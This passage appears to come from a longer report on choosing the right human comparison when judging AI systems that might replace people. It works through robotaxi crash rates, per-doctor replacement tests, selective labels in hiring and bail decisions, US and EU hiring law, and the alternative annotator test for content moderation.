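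Robotaxis mostly compete with taxis and services such as Uber, but Waymo says no public data cover those drivers' crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes. Researchers have made partial attempts at this comparison in San Francisco. *Dynamic Benchmarks* cites one that used insurance and vehicle-tracking data from a rental fleet whose drivers mainly carried passengers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers and found that automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers did.

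Whether driverless cars are compared with private cars or taxis also affects how to treat empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's count, 31 had nobody inside. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the more severe crashes of all companies' driverless cars, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. An empty robotaxi is an improvement on a taxi between fares, which still carries a driver who could be injured. Compared with a private car, though, a robotaxi's empty miles are often miles that nobody would otherwise have driven.

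Waymo replies that its cars also have 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag inflates, an outcome it says does not depend on whether anyone is in the car. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only part of its lead.

### Replacing only the doctors an algorithm beats

Crash rates vary among human drivers, while a fleet of identical robotaxis has a single rate. Doctors also vary in performance, and a hospital can replace some and keep others. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for replacing only the doctors whom an algorithm demonstrably outperforms.

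Suppose half of a hospital's doctors find 95% of diseased scans, the other half find 75%, and all raise equally many false alarms. An AI that finds 86% beats the doctors' average of 85% but is worse than half of them. Replacing every doctor with the AI raises the hospital's detection rate by one point but lowers the rate for the stronger doctors' patients by nine. Replacing only the weaker half raises the hospital's rate to 90.5%. An AI can also beat the average and still be worse than most doctors. If nine doctors find 90% and one finds 40%, the average is still 85%, and an AI that finds 86% beats only one of the ten.

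Averages also mislead when doctors differ in caution. Lowering the threshold for flagging patients helps an algorithm find more disease but also raises more false alarms. Plotting disease found against false alarms at each threshold gives the ROC curve. A doctor is a single point on the same chart because they make only yes-or-no decisions. If that point lies below the curve, the algorithm has some threshold at which it finds more disease than the doctor with fewer false alarms.

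| | Healthy patients flagged | Diseased patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor, and the algorithm with a high threshold | 4% | 20% |
| Less cautious doctor, and the algorithm with a low threshold | 36% | 60% |
| Average of the two doctors | 20% | 40% |
| Algorithm with a middle threshold | 20% | 45% |

The algorithm beats the average of these two doctors by five points but cannot beat either of them, because the curve bends and the midpoint between two points on it lies below the curve. Feng and colleagues argue that studies claiming an algorithm outperforms "the" doctor have mostly overlooked this.

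They therefore judged doctors one at a time, using records from a free Chinese health check for couples planning a pregnancy. Doctors had labelled each couple normal or high-risk, and the records showed whether the birth was normal. About 5% of births were abnormal. The researchers kept the 584 doctors with more than 300 cases each, about 584,000 cases in all. They used 70% of the cases to train an algorithm, draw its curve and decide which doctors to replace, and the remaining 30% to check the result.

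Even with hundreds of cases, a doctor's score is uncertain. A typical doctor had about 400 cases in the larger set, and so perhaps 20 abnormal births. If a doctor flagged 28% of them, the 95% interval would extend about 19 points either way. The researchers tried two ways of allowing for this:

- The confidence-region method draws a region on the chart that should contain the doctor's true rates 95% of the time. It then takes the fewest false alarms and the most disease found anywhere in that region, and combines them into one very flattering point. The algorithm replaces the doctor only if that point is still below the curve.
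- The Bayesian method uses the doctor's record to work out how probable each pair of true rates is. It looks for the single threshold most likely to beat the doctor on both measures, and replaces the doctor if that probability is at least 95%.

The confidence-region method replaced 175 doctors and the Bayesian method 269, or 46%.

| | Abnormal births flagged | Normal births wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
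| All 584 doctors | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| 175 replaced, thresholds set to find more | 33.3% | 20.2% |
| 175 replaced, thresholds set for fewer false alarms | 29.7% | 18.4% |
| 269 replaced | 33.2% | 18.6% |

The improvement is large, but the doctors were a weak baseline. They flagged couples who went on to have an abnormal birth only slightly more often than other couples. The algorithm still missed two-thirds of abnormal births. Birth outcomes may also be an unfair measure of some doctors. If a doctor spotted and treated an infection and the birth was then normal, the data would count a useful warning as a false alarm.

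The burden of proof mattered more than the choice of statistical method. When Feng and colleagues made replacement the default and kept only doctors who were demonstrably better than the algorithm, just six or seven stayed. The data were sufficient to classify 269 doctors as worse than the algorithm and about seven as better, but not to classify the remaining 300 or more. Whether to replace that last group depends on whether one trusts the current doctors or the algorithm by default.

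The method also treats doctors unequally, because it is easier to show that a doctor performs worse than the algorithm when there are more cases to judge. Doctors with long records are therefore replaced sooner than equally weak colleagues with short ones. The algorithm replaced 51% of doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 40% of those who had worked only in county hospitals. That may help rural patients, who often have weaker doctors. But a hospital that keeps replacing doctors as soon as their records are long enough to show they are worse would have few experienced doctors left, and the researchers acknowledge that junior doctors may need to make some mistakes to become good ones.

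### People who use AI

A hospital that can buy an AI to replace its doctors can usually also give it to them as an adviser. The fair comparator may then be a doctor who uses the AI. Of the clinic's 100 diseased scans, the doctors and the AI both found 72, the doctors alone found 13 and the AI alone found 8. If doctors accept a share a of the AI's extra finds, and the AI talks them out of a share d of their own, they will find

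72 + 13 × (1 − d) + 8 × a

Without help, doctors found 85 cases, including 13 that the AI missed, and the AI found 8 that they missed. If they accept three-quarters of those 8 and keep all their own finds, they would find 91. If they accept half of the 8 and drop half of the 13, they would find 82 or 83. The AI helps only when 8a is greater than 13d, where a is the share of the 8 that doctors accept and d is the share of the 13 that they drop. Both shares depend on how well doctors can tell when the AI is right.

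Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when it was better than people. They also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks such as writing. In medicine, Feng and colleagues cite five studies in which seeing an algorithm's predictions clearly improved doctors' performance, and two from 2024 in which it made some doctors perform worse.

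This pattern suggests that the stricter comparison, with people aided by the AI, matters less where the AI is already much better than people. Adding a person there may achieve little or do harm, and an AI that passes against unaided people will often pass against aided ones too. The clinic's doctors, however, are more sensitive than its AI, so doctors using the AI could plausibly do better than either alone, and replacing them would lose that gain.

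The comparator can also improve while a trial is under way. In MASAI, radiologists with AI support were 6.7 percentage points more sensitive than those without it, so an AI working alone that matched the unaided radiologists would fall outside a five-point non-inferiority margin against the aided ones. A hospital that adopted the MASAI procedure last year should therefore compare any autonomous system with that procedure.

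### No service at all

If nobody would otherwise do the task, the baseline is leaving it undone, so false alarms count against the AI but missed cases do not. The clinic's AI missed five more diseased patients than its doctors did but raised 297 fewer false alarms. Compared with leaving the scans unread, it found 80 more diseased patients and raised 198 more false alarms, or about 2.5 for each patient found.

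But "no service" often means that the service comes later. If a night scan would otherwise wait until morning for a doctor who finds 85% of cases, the harm the AI prevents overnight has to outweigh its five additional misses. A few hours matter a great deal for a suspected stroke but hardly at all for a slow-growing tumour. A hospital could avoid the choice by having the AI read such scans at night and a doctor read them again in the morning.

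In driving, the equivalent is a journey nobody would have made by car. Every crash on such a journey is an addition, however safe the car. Suppose a share q of a fleet's miles replaces human driving and the rest are new. With 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for people, the fleet reduces crashes if

3.77 × q > 0.67

so q has to be above about 18%. Because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, at least 36% of the miles with passengers have to replace human driving. That seems likely for a taxi service.

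The average driver may be too strict a baseline for some trips. A passenger who would otherwise have driven home drunk would have been much more dangerous than the average driver, though one who would have taken the bus would probably have been much less dangerous. A robotaxi company that serves many late-night passengers might prevent more harm than its crash rate suggests.

### Data that would settle the choice

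A system that might take over now should be compared with whatever would happen without it. The evidence needed depends on what that alternative is.

| Without the AI, who would do the task? | Data needed |
|---|---|
| The usual mix of people | Their results on the cases the AI would take, in the same proportions |
| A particular person | Enough confirmed cases to judge that person, including misses |
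| People using the AI as an adviser | Results from ordinary use, including how often they accept or reject its advice |
| Nobody, or someone later | How many cases go undone, how long the others wait, and what happens to those people |

A hospital can find out what care patients would get without the AI by introducing it at random, for example on some nights and not others, while the rest of the clinic carries on as usual. On the nights without it, patients might see a specialist, see a tired general doctor or wait until morning. The hospital would still have to estimate how well a specialist it never hired would have done.

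A robotaxi company could ask a random sample of passengers how they would have travelled otherwise, and check the answers against what people do when no robotaxi is available. Roadside breath tests at random times and places could help estimate how many miles drunk people drive, which would give a crash rate for sober drivers. Taxi and ride-hailing companies already know how many miles their drivers cover and could publish that alongside the number of crashes those drivers have.

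Teoh and colleagues want US regulators to require all driverless-car companies to report their miles by month, place and type of operation. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, including figures for the small cells used in the reweighting. Federal rules require its competitors to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders usually can't calculate those companies' crash rates and compare them with those of any group of drivers.

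## Hiring, where outcomes are known only for people who were hired

An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job. That makes it hard to compare a hiring tool with the recruiters it might replace, because the company often didn't hire the applicants the tool and the recruiters disagree about.

Suppose a company has 1,000 applicants and its recruiters hire 100 of them. A year later, 60 of the hires are doing well. The company then runs an AI system on the same applications, and the system also picks 100 people, 40 of whom the recruiters had hired.

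| | Applicants | Doing well after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both | 40 | 28 |
| Chosen only by the recruiters | 60 | 32 |
| Chosen only by the AI | 60 | Unknown |
| Chosen by neither | 840 | Unknown |

If all 60 people only the AI picked would have failed, its success rate would have been 28%. If all of them would have done well, it would have been 88%. The recruiters' 60% is well inside that range, so we can't tell from the records which is better. The AI beats the recruiters only if more than 32 of those 60 people would have done well. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. A company with 100,000 applicants and the same overlap between the AI's and the recruiters' picks would still have a 60-point range.

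Two shortcuts give unreliable estimates of the AI's success rate. The first is to score it only on the 40 people both it and the recruiters chose, which gives 70%. The recruiters' other hires succeeded only 53% of the time, which suggests the AI can sort people the recruiters have already approved. But the recruiters had met those 40 people and liked them, which isn't true of the AI's other picks. The second shortcut is to count every rejected applicant as a failure, which gives the AI 28%. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe this as a common way to train screening software, but avoid it because it treats the recruiter's decision as always right.

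Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians had long studied a related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. Medical researchers can partly avoid it by waiting. MASAI, for example, counted cancers that appeared later in women whose scans had looked normal. Employers can't follow up in the same way, because rejected applicants go to work somewhere else.

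The problem is worse when people have information the software doesn't. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who knows more about a defendant than the file records. A recruiter may likewise have rejected someone with an excellent résumé for being rude on the phone.

An employer can narrow the range by assuming that the AI's other 60 picks would succeed no more often than the people both sides chose (70%) and no less often than applicants drawn at random (perhaps 30%). The AI's success rate is then between 46% and 70%. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the employer can't confirm either from its records.

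### How well recruiters choose

Psychologists measure a selection method by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers the same way. According to Persona IQ's *Structured interviews* (2026), a vendor's article, the 2022 re-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from the professional body for organisational psychologists, reports that structured interviews predicted performance best of all the methods compared.

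Structured interviews explain about 18% of the variation in job performance and unstructured ones about 4%, based on squaring the correlation between interview ratings and performance. Recruiting News Network's *Are Job Interviews Failing Us?* (2024) gives 9% for interviews in general.

These are weak predictors, but they still help. Suppose a company hires the 10% of applicants with the highest interview scores, and both scores and performance follow bell curves. About 63 of every 100 hires would perform better than the average applicant if the interviews were unstructured, and about 79 if they were structured, compared with 50 if the company hired by lottery.

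Selective labels affect these estimates too, because researchers have performance ratings only for people who were hired. Hires all have fairly high interview scores, which makes the correlation between scores and performance look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.42 and a company hires the top fifth by interview score, the correlation among its hires will be only about 0.21. Researchers correct for this but disagree about how much. A well-known 1998 analysis estimated a correlation above 0.50 for structured interviews, but Sackett and colleagues concluded that its corrections were too large.

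The human baseline therefore depends heavily on how a company interviews. Software with a correlation of 0.30 would beat managers who chat informally with applicants but lose to the same managers using structured interviews, which have a fixed list of questions and a scoring guide. A company can adopt structured interviews without buying software, so it should compare the software with them even if it doesn't use them yet. According to Huffcutt and Murphy's *Structured interviews*, structured interviews also disadvantage racial groups less than other leading methods such as work samples and tests of general mental ability.

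### Finding out about rejected applicants

The most direct method is for the company to hire 15 of the AI's 60 other picks, chosen at random. If eight did well, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate among all 60 would run from about 30% to 75%, and the AI's overall success rate would be between about 46% and 73%. That range is much narrower than 28% to 88%, and it needs no assumptions about the recruiters. But the company would make perhaps seven poor hires, which is why few employers use this method.

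A cheaper method relies on some recruiters being stricter than others. Suppose the company splits its 1,000 applications at random between two recruiters. The strict one hires 40 people, of whom 26 do well. The lenient one hires 60, of whom 34 do well. If the lenient recruiter would have hired everyone the strict one chose, then eight of the 20 extra hires did well, which suggests a success rate of about 40% for applicants just below the strict recruiter's standard. Doing the same calculation separately for applicants with high and low AI scores shows whether the scores predict which borderline applicants will do well.

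This method takes many thousands of applications, because with groups this small, those eight extra good workers could be luck. It also provides no information about applicants whom every recruiter would reject. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) concludes that the assumptions needed to calculate an algorithm's exact error rate this way are too strong.

The third approach is to accept a range for the AI's result, as in the example of the 1,000 applicants, and check whether the entire range is better or worse than the human result. This works surprisingly well in some settings, and the clearest example comes from a courtroom.

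### The bail experiment

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk from their age and eight other facts, mostly about their criminal record, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. The court learns whether a person would have been arrested again after release on a signed promise only if the judge releases them that way.

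Random assignment is enough to compare the judge with and without the algorithm. Suppose that in each half of the cases, 700 people would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge alone releases 520 of them, 180 face cash bail unnecessarily. If the judge with the algorithm releases 530, 170 do. Nobody can observe the 700, but the difference of 10 doesn't depend on that number, because randomisation makes it about equal in both halves.

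Judging the algorithm alone is harder, since no court let it decide. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts for the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation. The algorithm and the judge disagreed in 284 of them:

- The judge released 195 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail. The court knows what these people did next.
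- The judge required cash bail from 89 people whom the algorithm would have released. Nobody knows what they would have done.

About a quarter of people in the experiment were arrested for a new offence. If that was also true of the 195, following the algorithm would have meant unnecessary cash bail for about 146 of them. At best, it would have spared all 89 of the others unnecessary bail. So the algorithm would have imposed unnecessary bail on between 57 and 146 more people than the judge did. It could also have released anywhere from 49 fewer to 40 more people who were then arrested again.

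The paper's own bounds, which also use the cases where the judge saw the recommendation, show the same pattern. The algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear difference in releases followed by a new arrest. Showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to the error rate. The judge alone was the better choice if an unnecessary bail requirement is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. For lower ratios, down to 0.01, the data couldn't show which was better.

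The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same facts about each person and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and imposed more unnecessary bail. These are interim results covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and neither system had close to a full case file. A current model that could read the police report might do better.

The bounds were useful here because the algorithm was stricter than the judge, so most of their disagreements were about people the judge had released. In hiring, the disagreements are usually about people the recruiters rejected. An employer can fully score a tool that only removes names from the recruiters' list, because it knows how everyone on the list performed. It can't fully score a tool that adds names, and finding overlooked talent is one of the main reasons to buy a hiring tool.

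### Screening résumés

Li and colleagues used all three kinds of evidence in a study of a Fortune 500 company hiring consultants, analysts and data scientists. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of them after reading the résumé, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained algorithms on the applications from before 2018 and tested them on the later ones. They counted an algorithm's choice of applicant as a success if that person would be hired after an interview.

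The first analysis covered only people the company had interviewed. Those with high algorithm scores were much more likely to be hired. Whether an interviewee was hired had almost no relation to how strongly recruiters tended to favour applicants of that type.

Second, they estimated results for all the algorithms' picks by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the ones recruiters had passed over. If recruiters had interviewed one in ten applicants of a certain type, each one interviewed would count as ten. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the applicants a standard algorithm picked for interview, compared with 10% of those the recruiters picked. The method fails if recruiters know something that isn't in the data. That is less of a worry here than in the bail study, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised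 information as the algorithm.

Third, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applications at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If strict recruiters were good at spotting hidden weaknesses, the people they passed should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Among borderline applicants, those with high algorithm scores were more likely to be hired.

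The main weakness is that the study measures success by whether applicants were hired. A hire means that the company's interviewers liked the applicant, so the study shows that the algorithm predicts interviewers' decisions better than recruiters do. For the few employees with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithm's scores also tracked those outcomes better than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters, but the researchers call this evidence noisy.

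A second algorithm was designed to reduce selective labels over time. A standard algorithm keeps choosing the kinds of people the company has hired before, so it never learns about anyone else. The second algorithm scores each applicant at the top of the range of plausible estimates, so it favours the kinds of applicants the company knows little about, and it learns from the results. The company would have hired 27% of the applicants it picked, five percentage points less than for the standard algorithm but far more than for the recruiters. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of its picks, compared with 9.4% of the recruiters' and 4.2% of the standard algorithm's.

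### Trials of AI interviewers

The largest randomised trial tested an AI that interviews applicants but doesn't judge them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, a phone interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

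| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

This design avoids selective labels by counting successes among all applicants rather than only those hired. The AI group produced 17% more workers who stayed a month, with a confidence interval from about 8% to 28%. An employer who wanted the AI to be no worse than its recruiters would accept that result, while one who required a 10% lead would not. The extra offers don't seem to have gone to weaker applicants, since people offered a job after an AI interview were slightly more likely to be working there a month later.

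The AI's greater consistency may explain part of the gain. The median AI interview covered nine of the 14 topics in the recruiters' guide, and the median human interview covered five. That fits the evidence on structured interviews. The firm might have achieved some of the same gain by making its recruiters follow the guide.

In 5% of the AI's interviews, the applicant refused to continue talking to a machine, and 7% had technical failures. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and gave them higher scores, which may account for some of the extra offers. One month is a short time to judge an employee, although the abstract of a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in the productivity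 of the people hired. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, on a follow-up study, reports that offering the choice helps employers and highly skilled applicants but leaves less experienced applicants worse off than if they were assigned an interviewer.

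A newer trial compares recruiters' judgments directly with an AI tool's. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. A year later, the researchers looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn, including those of people who hadn't got one of the advertised jobs. This gets around the selective labels problem, because rejected applicants' careers with other employers provide the missing outcomes. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether people had found work and how senior they were.

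Candidates who find a job do not necessarily do it well. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool, so it may partly be predicting who will pass the same test at another company. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a candidate's answer to the first question influenced how the recruiters marked the rest.

Avery and colleagues found that interviews can drive away many applicants, a loss that comparing scores would miss. Requiring applicants to record answers on a website, without an interviewer, reduced the share who continued their application by about 45 percentage points compared with no interview, while a live online interview reduced it by 17. The best-qualified applicants were among those put off. In *Better Together (2025)*, which tested AI interview reports as an aid to recruiters, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview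 completed it. An employer should therefore count good hires per 100 applicants, because a tool that judges interviews better can still produce fewer good hires if half the applicants leave.

None of these trials let software make the final hiring decision. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none that established that this would be safe.

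### What the law compares

An employer can't see how rejected applicants would have performed, but it can see how many people from each group it rejected. The four-fifths rule in the 1978 US guidelines compares the groups' selection rates. A tool fails if any group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, regardless of how the recruiters did before.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 jobs, and a trial has revealed how many of each procedure's choices would do well.

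| | Men hired | Women hired | Women's rate as a share of men's | Hires who do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 62 | 38 | 61% | 60 |
| Tool A | 56 | 44 | 79% | 75 |
| Tool B | 50 | 50 | 100% | 45 |

Tool A fails the rule even though it hires more women and chooses better workers than the recruiters do, while Tool B passes despite being worse than the recruiters at finding good workers. The guidelines also let agencies consider sample size and statistical significance, which would help Tool A, because a gap of 56 to 44 would arise by chance about one time in five. The requirement that no group end up worse off can't be applied to these hiring rates, because with 100 jobs one group can gain places only if another loses them.

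In the résumé study, the researchers estimated that both algorithms were far better than the recruiters at choosing people the company would hire, but all three procedures would fail a four-fifths test with Black and Hispanic applicants combined. These applicants made up about 13% of the total. Calculated from their share of each procedure's choices, their interview rate was about 69% of everyone else's with the recruiters and about 29% with the standard algorithm. With the exploring algorithm, everyone else's rate was about 47% of theirs. Agencies would look at each group separately.

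In the United States, the rule matters less than it did. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law against unintentional discrimination, and the EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, still lets applicants sue over a practice that disadvantages one group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, applicants can win if they identify an equally useful alternative that affects the group less and the employer refuses to adopt it. This is the closest US law comes to comparing a tool with another procedure, such as a structured interview. Software makers face suits too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that an age-discrimination claim over Workday's screening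 tools could proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that replaces or substantially assists a hiring decision. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate as a share of the highest group's, as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 50% and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone suing under another law. The law doesn't require an audit of recruiters' decisions, so readers of the summary can't tell whether the software widened or narrowed the gap.

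The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its makers must manage risks, check their data for bias, state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell candidates that they are using it. The Act doesn't say how accurate the system must be, or require that it do better than a recruiter. The Act, passed in 2024, set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. EU data protection law also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine. For most European employers, the practical comparison is therefore between recruiters who use AI and recruiters who don't.

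## Content moderation, where reviewers disagree about the right answer

When a platform removes a post, nothing that happens later shows whether the post broke the rules, whereas an employer can wait a year to see whether a new hire does well. The rules rely on words such as "hateful" and "threatening", and trained reviewers apply those words differently when a post is a joke or a quotation, or contains a slur that members of a group use about themselves.

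Researchers and platforms usually resolve disagreements by having several reviewers label the same post and treating the majority's label as the ground truth. The people who determine the ground truth are therefore often the reviewers the AI might replace, or people much like them.

How much reviewers agree depends on the task. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.88 for labelling simple photographs, 0.72 for abuse aimed at chatbots, 0.53 for hate speech and 0.20 for whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe.

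### What a majority vote hides

Suppose every post has a right answer, and three reviewers each find it 80% of the time, independently. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time, so it is wrong on 104 of every 1,000 posts. Here is how different judges would score against that majority.

| | Truly right | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that always predicts the majority | 89.6% | 100% |
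| An AI that is never wrong | 100% | 89.6% |
| An AI exactly as good as one reviewer | 80% | 73.8% |
| One of the three reviewers | 80% | 84% |

The perfect AI loses ten points for being right when the majority was wrong, while the AI that copies the majority's mistakes gets full marks. In the last two rows, the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate, but the reviewer scores ten points higher because their own vote helped form the majority. An AI would have to be right about 93% of the time to match the score of a reviewer who is right 80% of the time.

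Some posts have no right answer. If 60% of trained reviewers would remove a post, a panel of three will vote to remove it about 65% of the time. Two separate panels would agree only 54% of the time, and on average no AI could match a panel's decision more than 65% of the time. A platform that required 90% agreement on posts like these would set a standard its own reviewers can't meet.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that often only one reviewer, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises what is offensive in hate speech. A majority vote discards that reviewer's label, even when it is the better judgment.

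### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test for researchers who want a language model to replace annotators, the people who label examples. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 examples that all of them have labelled. With posts and reviewers, it works like this:

1. Leave one reviewer out. For each post, work out what share of the remaining reviewers gave the same label as the AI, and what share gave the same label as the reviewer who was left out.
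2. Count the posts on which the AI's share is at least as high as the reviewer's, and the posts on which the reviewer's is at least as high as the AI's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the reviewer's percentage, because the AI is cheaper. Then test whether the AI's percentage is significantly higher than what remains. This is a non-inferiority test against one person.
4. Repeat the test with each reviewer left out in turn, and correct the results for the number of tests.
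5. Approve the AI if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

Leaving out a reviewer's own vote when scoring that reviewer removes the advantage of voting for oneself. Suppose reviewers A, B and C and an AI each decide whether to keep or remove 100 posts.

| How the reviewers voted | Posts | AI agreed with the majority | AI disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 76 | 64 | 12 |
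| A was alone | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B was alone | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C was alone | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The first comparison leaves out A and scores both A and the AI on how well they match B and C. If B and C disagree, A and the AI each match one of them and tie. They also tie if they give the same label. The AI beats A only on the three posts where it sided with B and C against A. A beats the AI on the 12 posts where the AI disagreed with all three reviewers. So the AI does at least as well as A on 88 of the 100 posts, and A does at least as well as the AI on 97, a nine-point lead for A.

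With a margin of 15 points, the test statistic is the lead minus the margin, divided by the lead's standard error: (0.09 − 0.15) ÷ 0.038 = −1.58. The p-value is 0.058, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the AI if it really trailed by the full 15 points.

| Reviewer left out | AI at least as good | Reviewer at least as good | Reviewer's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
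| A | 88 | 97 | 9 points | 0.058 |
| B | 88 | 95 | 7 points | 0.027 |
| C | 88 | 88 | None | 0.0015 |

The AI doesn't have to win every test to pass, so the results need a correction for multiple tests. Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which suits tests that reuse the same labels. It divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 to get 0.0273. With three tests, the smallest p-value must be no more than a third of that (0.0091), the next no more than two-thirds (0.0182) and the largest no more than all of it. Only C's result is small enough, so the AI beats one of the three reviewers and fails. Without the correction, it would beat B and C and pass.

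The margin matters even more than the correction. At 20 points the AI beats all three reviewers, and at 10 points it beats none. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points when the annotators are experts, 15 for trained workers and 10 for crowd workers, who are recruited online for small tasks. Experts cost the most, so replacing them saves the most, but this rule also allows the AI to fall furthest short where people do the job best. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that the researcher can justify, including by the cost of mistakes, and a platform could compare that cost with its savings directly. If a contractor's decision costs five cents and the model's costs half a cent, the platform saves $45,000 on a million decisions. If the model trails A by nine points, about 90,000 more of those decisions go against the other reviewers, so the platform saves 50 cents for each one. That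 saving might justify misjudging a joke, but it would hardly justify missing a threat.

Calderon and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no decisions like these, an AI gets the best possible score by predicting the majority every time, so it gains nothing on the test by being right when the majority is wrong. On the 12 posts where the AI disagreed with everyone, it might have noticed that someone was quoting an insult to condemn it. The paper's version of the test for a single trusted expert helps because it measures whether the AI or the ordinary reviewers match the expert more often. A platform could ask its senior policy staff to label a random sample of posts for this comparison. Checking only the posts where the AI and the reviewers disagree would take less work but would miss every mistake they share.

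Like the program that called every scan healthy, an AI that removes nothing could do well in a test on randomly chosen posts if reviewers keep most of them. In one of the paper's datasets, human raters gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would pass. The remedy is to weight each example by how rare its label is. If reviewers keep 90 posts out of 100 and remove 10, each removed post counts nine times as much as each kept one.

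For hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to posts that even one reviewer flagged, or to reviewers from the groups under attack. Both are reasonable, but each changes which answers are treated as correct, so the platform has to decide whose judgment counts before it can measure performance.

### Results from 2025 and a newer test

The 2025 paper ran the test on ten datasets with six models of that time. None came from content moderation. The datasets included restaurant reviews, photographs of skin lesions, and replies to questions from LGBTQ teenagers. The models in this table got instructions but no worked examples.

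| Model | Datasets passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 of 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 8 |

At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets, and on a ninth when the prompt included four examples. A model's raw agreement with the majority was a poor predictor of whether it would pass. GPT-4o passed a task with 16 possible answers despite matching the majority on only 38% of items, because any two people agreed 33% of the time. It failed a task comparing two chatbot conversations, although it matched the majority on 68% of items. Results also varied within the skin lesion task, where the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

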